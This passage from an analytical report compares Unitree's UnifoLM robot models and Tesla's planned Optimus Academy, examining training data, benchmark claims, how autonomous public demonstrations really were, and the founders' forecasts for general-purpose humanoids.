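While researching the loop, Unitree was also releasing robot models under the name UnifoLM. People chose the data and design for these models, so the models indicate what Unitree could do by ordinary methods.

The first of them, *UnifoLM-WMA-0*, came out in September 2025. It is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change when the robot moves. It can help a robot choose its next action, or replace a simulator by generating what the robot would see after each movement. Its use as a simulator could matter for the loop, because a model that has learned from real recordings may capture details that are hard to program, such as how cloth falls.

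In January 2026 Unitree followed it with *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Unitree started from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it to predict actions, using about 340 hours of recordings from real robots. On LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks, it averaged a 98.7% success rate, compared with 97.1% for the next-best model in Unitree's table. Unitree took the scores from papers and project pages, and the top models are now so close to 100% that the test can barely separate them. Unitree describes the model's performance on 12 kinds of task with a real G1 as stable, but its project page gives no success rate.

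UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3, released in July, was for household and care work. The demonstration video includes a G1 loading a plate into a dishwasher, fetching a blue medicine box and stopping a hospital bed when someone says "stop", according to IT之家's *宇树发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型，支持全模态交互理解* (2026). The video again includes no success rates, so viewers cannot tell how many attempts each scene took.

The largest release was UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 on 10 September. It has six billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Unitree trained it on about 2,500 hours of robot data, seven times as much as it used for VLA-0. The single model covers 64 tasks, 54 at a table and ten involving the whole body. The tasks include making a bed, taking out rubbish and putting clothes in a washing machine.

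WLA-1.0 also predicts how a scene will change, but only for the parts that will move. When a robot folds a towel, only the towel and the patch of table underneath it change, so a model that generates the whole future image uses much of its computing power on parts of the room that stay the same. Unitree also has the model predict hand position, finger movement and lower-body movement together, so that the legs can support what the arms are doing.

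Most of the published scores belong to a smaller companion model, UnifoLM-ER-1, which reasons about space and objects. It led the open models in Unitree's comparison on seven of 16 tests. It scored 82.0 on Where2Place, which tests choosing where to put something, against 69.0 for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 88.9 on EmbSpatial, against Astra's 83.3, according to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The scores come from several sources with different test conditions, so the smaller gap on EmbSpatial may not mean much.

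凤凰网 compares these results to an eye test. A robot can identify exactly where a cup should go and still drop it. The figure of 64 tasks has a similar limit, because it counts the jobs the model attempts, not how often it finishes them. Unitree ran all of them on its own G1, so it is also unclear how well the model would work on another company's robot.

Outsiders could check some of this because, by 14 September, developers could download ER-1, the main network's weights (its trained parameters) and two datasets. The code for further training and the weights of a more complete version were due later.

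ER-1's scores count slightly against Wang's plan. If a small model with robot-specific training can beat GPT-6 Astra at judging where objects should go, then waiting for better general models isn't enough, and specialised data can still help a lot. But ER-1 builds on one of Alibaba's general models, so Unitree also benefited from work it didn't have to pay for.

The 2,500 hours were expensive to collect. More than 500 of them come from a public dataset of people teleoperating G1s in real homes, which Unitree made with the companies BitRobot and Hugging Face. An hour of teleoperation produces less than an hour of usable data, because operators make mistakes and someone has to sort and label the recordings. Doubling the data this way requires paying for roughly twice as much human work.

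### Tesla's Optimus Academy

Tesla never had that cost with its cars, because customers can provide examples of how people handle a junction or a cyclist as they drive, without being paid. Optimus has no customers yet, so no large fleet collects data for it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* that Musk proposed on the October call to collect the data from the 10,000 to 20,000 robots in the planned Optimus Academy.

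Elluswamy said that Tesla's robots would first learn by watching people and then continue by "self-play". Stanciuc cites a Business Insider report that trainers at Fremont wore helmets with cameras to record tasks for Optimus. In July, Elluswamy had described Tesla's factory workers as "a broad fleet of humans", according to PYMNTS. These workers are the closest equivalent Optimus has to the drivers of Tesla's cars.

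Video of people is cheap and plentiful, but it leaves out much of what a robot needs. A video of a worker plugging in a cable does not record how hard the fingers squeeze, and a robot's hand has different joints and a different grip. Teleoperation records the movement of the robot's own joints, so the data fits the robot exactly, but a person has to operate the robot for every hour recorded.

Practice includes the robot's own mistakes and what happened next, which the other two mostly lack. A skilled worker rarely fumbles a cable, so a robot that learns only from skilled workers sees few examples of how to recover. After thousands of its own fumbles, it could learn which small corrections keep it from dropping the object. This is the best argument for the Academy, since Wang and Musk both regard handling objects as a major obstacle.

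Musk's comparison with a toddler makes the process sound simpler than it is. Self-play became famous in board games, where a program plays against itself and the rules determine the winner. A robot wiping a table has no opponent, and there is no rule for determining whether the table is clean. If 10,000 robots each tried a task every two minutes for eight hours a day, they would make 2.4 million attempts daily. People could score only a tiny sample, so Tesla would need an AI to judge the rest.

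Tesla therefore depends on automatic scoring even more than Unitree does. If the scoring system counted an error like the kneeling robot's as a success, the whole fleet would learn it. Tesla would also have to reset each task after every attempt. Robots can do this for some tasks, such as when one unpacks a box that another has packed, but a spilled drink is harder to undo.

### How much data 20,000 robots would add

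The amount of practice grows in proportion to the fleet:

hours of data = number of robots × useful hours per day × days

If 10,000 robots each manage eight useful hours a day, they produce 80,000 hours daily, 32 times the 2,500 hours behind WLA-1.0. These hours are not equivalent, since Unitree's are mostly people showing a robot how to do something and many of Tesla's would be failures. Even so, no company could pay enough operators to match such a fleet's output.

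Ability grows much more slowly than data. In many areas of AI, each doubling of the training data reduces errors by a similar fraction. If that fraction is 10% for Optimus, going from 100 robots to 10,000, which is between six and seven doublings, would cut failures roughly in half. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 is one more doubling and would remove 10% of the remaining failures. Tesla should therefore see most of the benefit, if there is any, well before the Academy is full.

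The calculation also assumes that new data is as varied as the old. If a robot could meet 1,000 equally likely situations in a room, such as a mug lying on its side or a chair in the way, it would meet about 993 of them in its first 5,000 attempts and only about seven more in the next 5,000. If Tesla instead spread 10,000 attempts over ten rooms with 1,000 different situations each, the robots would meet about 6,300.

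Some repetition is still useful, because a robot has to practise a delicate grasp many times before it becomes reliable. But repetition in one place leads to near-perfect success there and a sharp fall elsewhere, as Wang described. Unitree has trained a robot to tidy a meeting room, using data it collected mainly in a single room. The robot can put that room back in order however people have messed it up, but another company's meeting room would be a much harder test.

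Tesla's cars encountered varied conditions because their owners drove them in many different places. In an Academy, Tesla would have to create that variety itself by changing the furniture, objects, lighting and jobs. What the robots practise on may therefore matter more than whether there are 10,000 or 20,000 of them. Unitree, by contrast, has robots in many universities and companies, but their owners may not share what the robots record.

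### The computer in the robot

Neither company can be sure yet what kind of AI to train on all this data. Wang described two main approaches, one using models that turn images and words into actions and the other using models that predict how the world will change. Unitree released a model of each kind within five months and then combined the two approaches in WLA-1.0. Tesla still listed AI among Optimus's unsolved problems in October.

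Tesla could reuse most of its recordings if it changed its model's design. Video of a worker plugging in a cable, for example, would still be useful for training a new model. Data from robots practicing becomes outdated sooner, because it is full of the old model's particular mistakes. Tesla therefore has reason to settle the main design before it fills the Academy with robots, but also to start with a few hundred, since it may need their data to choose a design.

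The AI5 chip, due in Optimus around April 2027, matters because a robot has to react quickly. In one Unitree demonstration, a G1 moved in response to spoken requests, but it took several seconds because computers elsewhere had to generate and check each movement before sending it back. That delay is fine for a wave but too long for catching a glass that starts to slip.

Running a model on the robot's own chip avoids the delay of running it remotely, but limits how large the model can be. A faster chip such as AI5 could let Tesla use a larger model without making Optimus slower. If Tesla opens the Academy before AI5 is ready, the first robots will have to practise with a model that fits the older computer. They could still collect useful data, but Tesla would have to train the larger model again afterwards.

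This is less of a problem for Unitree's loop, because the large model can take minutes to write a program in a data centre, and the G1 needs only enough computing power to run it. The robot is less flexible, though, because it can't draw on the large model's full knowledge when something unexpected happens mid-task. Unitree could use a large model to choose an action every few seconds and a small one to control the hands.

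### What would support each plan

Unitree could test its plan by running the loop twice on a fixed list of new tasks, once with GPT-6 Astra and once with a later general model, using the same robots and the same number of staff hours. If the later model produced many more working skills, Wang would be right that Unitree can improve by using other companies' progress. The most useful measure would be the hours of human work per new skill. Wang has suggested that GPT-7 could bring a breakthrough in 2027, so such a comparison may soon be possible.

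A new model that plans better while the robot's hands keep missing would be a poor result for Unitree. Wang's account of GPT-6 Astra is already slight evidence of this problem. Language models learn mainly from text and images, which contain very little about how a slipping object feels, and the next model may have the same limitation.

To test the value of the Academy's large fleet, Tesla would need to train the same AI design on data from 100 robots, then 1,000, then 10,000, and try each version in rooms and with objects that were new to all the robots. If failures kept falling at every step, the fleet would be worth its cost, and smaller makers would struggle to catch up. If 1,000 robots in varied places did as well as 10,000 in similar ones, a rival with far fewer robots could match Tesla by choosing its tasks carefully.

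By early December there was more evidence for Unitree's approach than for Tesla's. Researchers had used language models to train robots since 2023, and GPT-6 Astra had controlled real robots, while Tesla's Academy was still a plan. But the best results were in walking, balancing and simple placing, and Tesla's plan addresses the harder problem of handling objects with fingers. Each company could also use the other's method. Tesla could have a language model write the scoring formulas for its Academy, and Unitree could set up a few thousand of its own cheap robots to practise.

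## What the robots had done without a human operator

In 2026 Unitree's humanoids assembled parts, tidied a meeting room and fetched a bottle of water, apparently without an operator. Less evidence is available for Optimus because Tesla had not officially unveiled the version it was building. None of the accounts of these demonstrations includes a success rate, so an outsider can't tell whether the robots could do the tasks reliably or were shown in the best of many attempts.

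| Demonstration | Control | Who says so | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree: martial arts at the Spring Festival Gala, February 2026 | Scripted | Tang and Huang | Falls in rehearsal |
| Unitree: assembly in its own factory, February 2026 | Autonomous, on trained tasks | Unitree | Success rate, amount of human help |
| Unitree: tidying a meeting room, described in August 2026 | Autonomous, trained mainly in one room | Wang | Success rate, time taken |
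| Unitree: H2-X rescue video, October 2026 | Not disclosed | – | Whether an operator took part |
| Unitree: fetching water with GPT-6, autumn 2026 | Autonomous | A host at Unitree's factory | Number of attempts, time taken |
| Tesla: dancing and serving guests, October 2024 | Largely teleoperated | News reports | What the robots did alone |
| Tesla: kung fu, October 2025 | No operator | Musk | Number of takes, whether the moves were fixed |
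| Tesla: handling objects in London, December 2026 | Not disclosed | – | Whether an operator took part |

### Learned moves in a fixed order

Unitree's robots did backflips and leapt over platforms at the 2026 Gala (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, Fortune). Wang credits the performance partly to AI training, while Tang and Huang describe the martial arts as preset, and these descriptions can both be right.

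Engineers often start such a routine by recording a person in a motion-capture suit and fitting the movements to the robot's joints. They then train virtual copies of the robot by reinforcement learning, with higher scores the more closely each joint follows the recording. The finished program can cope with a bad landing or a slippery patch of floor, but the recording sets each kick in advance. If a performer stood in the wrong place, the robot would still kick on schedule unless engineers had added a way to stop it.

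Wang said in August that Unitree had trained the movements for most of its usual demonstrations in advance, according to 雷峰网. This method uses AI but leaves the robot few decisions to make on stage.

Tesla's kung fu video may also show a scripted routine. Musk said that AI controlled the robot, with no teleoperation. The Rundown Robotics' *Optimus now does kung fu* said that the 36-second clip appeared to run at normal speed without obvious editing, and that Tesla had probably used motion capture and reinforcement learning. If so, Musk's statement could be true even if the routine was scripted.

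In the clip, Optimus ducks punches from a human trainer. The robot may have detected each punch as it came, or the trainer may have thrown them in a rehearsed order. Changing the order without warning would be a simple test.

Tesla's December 2025 video of Optimus running in its laboratory raises fewer doubts about remote control. The robot must have kept its own balance, because nobody could steer every leg joint by hand at that pace. But running through a clear room requires little judgement, and a person could still have set the direction and speed.

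### Races and football

The second World Humanoid Robot Games opened in Beijing on 22 August 2026, with 2,056 robots from 16 countries. Xinhua reported that many events ran fully autonomously. The Games are better evidence than a company's own video because organisers set the events and spectators see every attempt, including the falls.

The competition is weak evidence about Unitree, though, because the results Xinhua reported came from other makers' robots. One of them, Tien Kung Ultra, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, and jumped 2.88 metres from a standing start. Some of the 666 teams may have used Unitree's robots, since universities are its main customers, but Xinhua does not mention any that did.

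In his August speech, Wang said that a modified Unitree H1 had reached about 10 metres a second in April, and that a newer prototype had reached 12.66. Tien Kung Ultra averaged about 10.6 metres a second in its race. Wang's figures are top speeds, which are always higher than a sprinter's average, so they don't show whose robot would win.

Autonomy also requires different abilities in different sports. A sprinting robot has to stay upright and keep to its lane. A football robot has to find the ball, track the other players and decide where to kick, which is closer to the judgement that useful work requires. Football is still simpler than working in a kitchen, because it has fixed rules and one ball rather than hundreds of objects.

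### The factory video and Wang's admission

On 13 February 2026, Unitree posted a video of a humanoid doing assembly work. Chen reports that the post had 28 million views. The caption named the robot's AI model, UnifoLM-X1-0, and described the work as "an actual deployment" at Unitree's own factory. The share prospectus, published three months later, describes the same work as a pilot.

The prospectus is more credible, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in one. The caption may still be loosely true, since a robot assembling real parts in a factory is deployed there, even if only as a trial. But many viewers would have taken "deployment" to mean that robots were already doing part of the factory's regular work.

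Wang's August speech is also consistent with the prospectus. He said Unitree had worked with car factories since 2024 and had run simple tests of robots in its own factory. The robots could do some simple assembly, he said, but they were less efficient than people and had to be retrained for every new task. He gave this as the main reason robots were not yet widely used, and said most of Unitree's AI staff were working on getting robots into factories and homes.

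Retraining robots can use up all the labor they save, even when they do the job well. Suppose a new task takes 100 hours of staff time for collecting data, training and testing. A robot that works at half a person's speed does four hours of human work in an eight-hour shift, so it needs 25 shifts to make up for those hours. If the factory changes the product every month, after about 20 shifts, the robot saves less labor than its training took, so the factory loses out even if the robot itself is free.

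Unitree's factory is a hard place to start using robots because the company redesigns its products so often. A car plant that makes the same part for years would suit today's robots better. Faster robots would help both factories, but robots that could learn a changed assembly step from a short instruction would help Unitree much more.

Wang chose tidying a meeting room partly because it is a less demanding job. The robot has been trained to do seven or eight tasks in this one familiar room, and a single model switches between them without a person choosing the next one. It can also carry on if someone disturbs it. Wang admitted that the robot is slow and its movements are not smooth, because the model has to work out each action as it goes.

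Unitree has also shown a robot that makes up movements to match a spoken request, such as raising both arms, taking a few steps forward and walking back. The same request can produce slightly different movements from one day to the next. This variation hardly matters when the robot is waving, but assembly line work requires the same result every time. The system only generates movement, so Unitree had to combine it with another model before the robot could handle objects.

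The October H2-X video shows the most impressive actions but gives the least information. According to *Media Monitor*, Unitree claims about eight hours of endurance for the robot, compared with roughly three for the ordinary H2, but the caption describes the eight hours as standing time. Lifting a car would drain the battery much faster.

### What Optimus had done in public

On 10 October 2024, Optimus robots danced, served guests and chatted with them at a Tesla event. Several news outlets then reported that people had controlled much of this remotely, according to a Japanese website that records disputed public claims. An Nvidia executive argued that the robots still deserved praise.

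That defence is partly fair. If an operator can make a robot pour a drink, its arms and hands are good enough for the task, and it lacks the AI to do it alone. The event was therefore some evidence about Tesla's hardware. Many guests and investors took it as evidence about autonomy because Tesla had not made the operators' role clear. A later Optimus that served popcorn also turned out to have a remote operator.

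The most recent public appearance was in London on 5 and 6 December 2026. Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) relays reports that the robot waved to visitors and picked up objects from a table. The article is not a first-hand account, and the reports it draws on relied on social media posts from accounts that follow Tesla. This coverage doesn't show whether a person was controlling the robot, but remote control is a real possibility given Tesla's earlier events.

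Those reports called the London robot V2.5, an older version than the one Tesla was building in Fremont. Pictures of the third version, in gold and black, had leaked in September, according to Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026), but they can't show what the robot is able to do.

There are few details about Optimus's work inside Tesla. IT之家's *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026) reports that Tesla was using the robots to collect training data and on its production lines. It doesn't name the jobs they do there or describe how often people have to help, so the robots could be doing workers' jobs, practising them or just recording them. In January Musk had said that the robots were in the factories mainly to learn, and later reports don't show that this had changed.

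At the shareholder meeting in December, Musk said that a demonstration robot is relatively easy to make, and that the hard part is getting it to work reliably for a long time in the real world without engineers looking after it, 新浪网 reported. By that standard, even a genuine short video would prove little. Tesla would need to show something like a month of ordinary shifts, with a count of every time a person stepped in.

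### The video Musk promised

On 21 October Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks that were not pre-programmed would come "within a month or two", or by about 21 December. On 19 November he said it might take another month or two, which moved the deadline to about 19 January, although the video could still arrive by the original date.

In the November interview, Musk said that Tesla would show the robot once the demonstration was real enough, and that viewers would see how it behaves when someone interacts with it in everyday life. News coverage up to early December contains no sign of this demonstration. IT之家 took Musk's description to mean no task-specific programming, no remote control and no specially chosen setting, which is more than he had promised.

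The third version of Optimus was due to appear live at the Humanoids Summit in San Mateo, California, on 1 and 2 December, but it probably did not. There is no sign of an appearance in the coverage, and on 3 December Musk still had no date for the robot's official unveiling.

Musk also presented a system called "Groktimus" live. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes it as software that controls a computer in real time and can play games. It combines Tesla's vision technology with Grok, the AI model from Musk's company SpaceX. On the July call, Musk had described a similar project called Digital Optimus and said that a physical robot would need the same ability to use touch screens. A computer game doesn't involve physical weight or friction, so Groktimus provides very little evidence about whether Optimus can pick up a cup.

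### Could any humanoid do general work?

On Tesla's July call, Musk claimed that the demonstrations people see online are pre-programmed or remote controlled, and that no humanoid can do generalised tasks. Atlas's roof-rack sorting contradicts the first claim, as do the robots that competed without remote controls at the Beijing games a month after the call. Unitree's meeting-room robot also contradicts it, if Wang's description is accurate.

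The second claim had much better support. The day after Unitree's shares began trading, Wang said at the World Robot Conference that poor generalisation was the biggest obstacle for robot makers everywhere, even though he had a strong commercial reason to disagree with Musk.

The best evidence against Musk came in the autumn, when a host at Unitree's factory told Chen that Wang had sent a G1 controlled by GPT-6 to another room for some water, and that it slowly brought back a bottle. The robot had to understand the request, find its way, and recognise and grasp the bottle. Musk defines a useful humanoid as one that does a job because somebody asked for it, and the G1 seems to have met that definition that day.

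But this was one errand, and Chen heard about it second-hand. The story leaves out how many attempts Wang made, whether the robot had a map of the building and whether the bottle was easy to reach. GPT-6 also came out after Musk's July call, so even a very good result would show that his claim was going out of date, not that he was wrong at the time.

The clearest numbers come from a simpler machine, a fixed arm that did one easy task and did not have to balance. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at putting a block in a bowl, which is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

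A university with a G1 could run a much better test. The researchers would choose the tasks after the software was final, use rooms the robot had never entered, and count every attempt, including falls and human help. They would need many attempts. If the robot succeeded in 16 of 20, its true success rate could be between 56% and 94%. With 160 successes in 200 attempts, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%. The researchers would have to spread those attempts over many tasks, because 200 attempts at picking up the same cup would only measure how well the robot picks up that cup.

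Results like these would be better evidence than either man's word. For now, Musk's description of everyone else's demonstrations is not convincing, but his claim about general ability is fairly convincing, mainly because his biggest Chinese rival agrees with it.

### What Wang means by 80%

Wang has described his test for the "ChatGPT moment" in several ways. At the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai in November 2025, he said a humanoid in an unfamiliar setting should complete about 80% of the tasks people give it in speech or writing, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence*.

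By August 2026 there were two thresholds, with robots expected to complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings. A Unitree slide that Chen saw in November refers to unfamiliar tasks instead of settings, with robots succeeding 80% of the time on 80% of those tasks. The slide dates from 2025, so Wang may have been using both versions for some time.

The difference between these versions is bigger than it looks. Suppose a robot visits ten unfamiliar homes and receives ten requests in each.

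- Under the single threshold, it must complete about 80 of the 100 requests.
- Under the August version, it needs eight successes in each of eight homes, or 64 in all. It can fail at everything in the other two, perhaps because they have stairs.
- Under the slide's version, the requests would be ten new tasks, each tried ten times. The robot again needs only 64 successes, and there can be two tasks that it never manages, such as opening a jar.

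None of the versions defines "task". "Pick up the cup" and "tidy the room" are both spoken requests, but the second contains many smaller jobs. If a robot had an 80% chance of completing each of the eight jobs in Unitree's meeting room, it would complete all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). To complete all eight 80% of the time, it would need about a 97% chance on each.

Retrying a failed grasp once would raise a robot's chance of success on each job from 80% to 96%, and its chance of finishing the room from 17% to 72%. But the robot can only retry if it recognises the failure and hasn't broken anything. Wang's complaint that robots cannot correct small errors in the last few centimetres is partly about this ability to recognise a failure and retry.

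The thresholds also leave out speed. A robot that took an hour to fetch a bottle of water would still count as completing the task. A household might accept that but a factory would not, so robots could reach Wang's "ChatGPT moment" well before they are worth buying for industrial work.

### When the two men expected it

| Forecast | When it would come true |
|---|---|
| Wang, August 2025: breakthrough within five years at the latest | By August 2030 |
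| Wang, August 2026: two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | August 2028 to August 2036 |
| Wang, October 2026: one to two years | October 2027 to October 2028 |
| Musk, October 2026: AI, design and reliability solved | Around the end of 2027 |
| Musk, November 2026: household chores in 12 to 18 months | November 2027 to May 2028 |

Between August and October 2026, Wang moved his earliest date up by ten months and dropped the possibility of a long wait. Before then, he had not been getting more optimistic. The 2025 slide put the moment two to three years away, and a year later it was no closer. Quiroz-Gutierrez compared the August speech with the previous year's and noticed that Wang's slowest case had become much slower.

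Most of the change came from GPT-6. China Daily reports that Wang also thinks GPT-7, due in 2027, might completely remove the current bottlenecks. General AI has progressed fast enough to make this a reasonable prediction.

It is less clear why a better general model would fix the small errors just before a grasp. GPT-7 might recognise a failed grasp and find a better way to try again, but it could not make a worn joint more precise or give a hand a sense of touch.

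Wang was also more cautious about factories than about the "ChatGPT moment" itself. At the October event where he predicted that moment in one to two years, he said that companies would very likely solve generalisation and efficiency "in the next few years". He expects robots to tidy a room on a spoken command sooner, though reports of his speech on 22 October disagree about the date, ranging from the end of 2026 to 2028. The early date is plausible if he meant a room like the one in Unitree's demonstration, because the robot can already do most of that task. Tidying rooms in strangers' homes would require the generalisation that he expects later.

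Musk's forecasts depend more on Tesla's own work. Lambert reports that in October Tesla was still dealing with problems in the AI's basic design. Tesla had not yet built the thousands of robots meant to provide its training data, and the new chip was not due until about April 2027. That would leave roughly eight months to train and test the AI on it before the end of that year.

In July, Elluswamy cited Tesla's cars to investors as a reason for confidence in Optimus. The cars already take an address and handle the whole drive, and he expects Optimus to take a request and handle the whole task. The comparison is less encouraging about the timetable, because Tesla spent many years on self-driving, and driving is a single task.

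Reliability may be the hardest part to speed up. To learn whether a hand lasts a year, Tesla has to run it for the equivalent of a year. Testing around the clock fits three years of eight-hour shifts into one year, but the results apply only to the design tested, and the hand was still changing in October. If Tesla settles the design by spring 2027, it could have about two years' worth of wear data by December. If the design is still changing in autumn 2027, Tesla will not know by the end of that year whether the final hand lasts.

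In November Musk said the chores he had in mind were taking out the rubbish, washing the dishes and putting them away. Washing up is hard for a robot hand because the plates are wet, slippery and breakable, and water can get inside it. He expects Optimus to do complicated jobs with many steps in heavy industry first and in homes later. In December he said robots could reach homes in about a year, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. That is about five months before the later end of his November forecast for when they could wash dishes.
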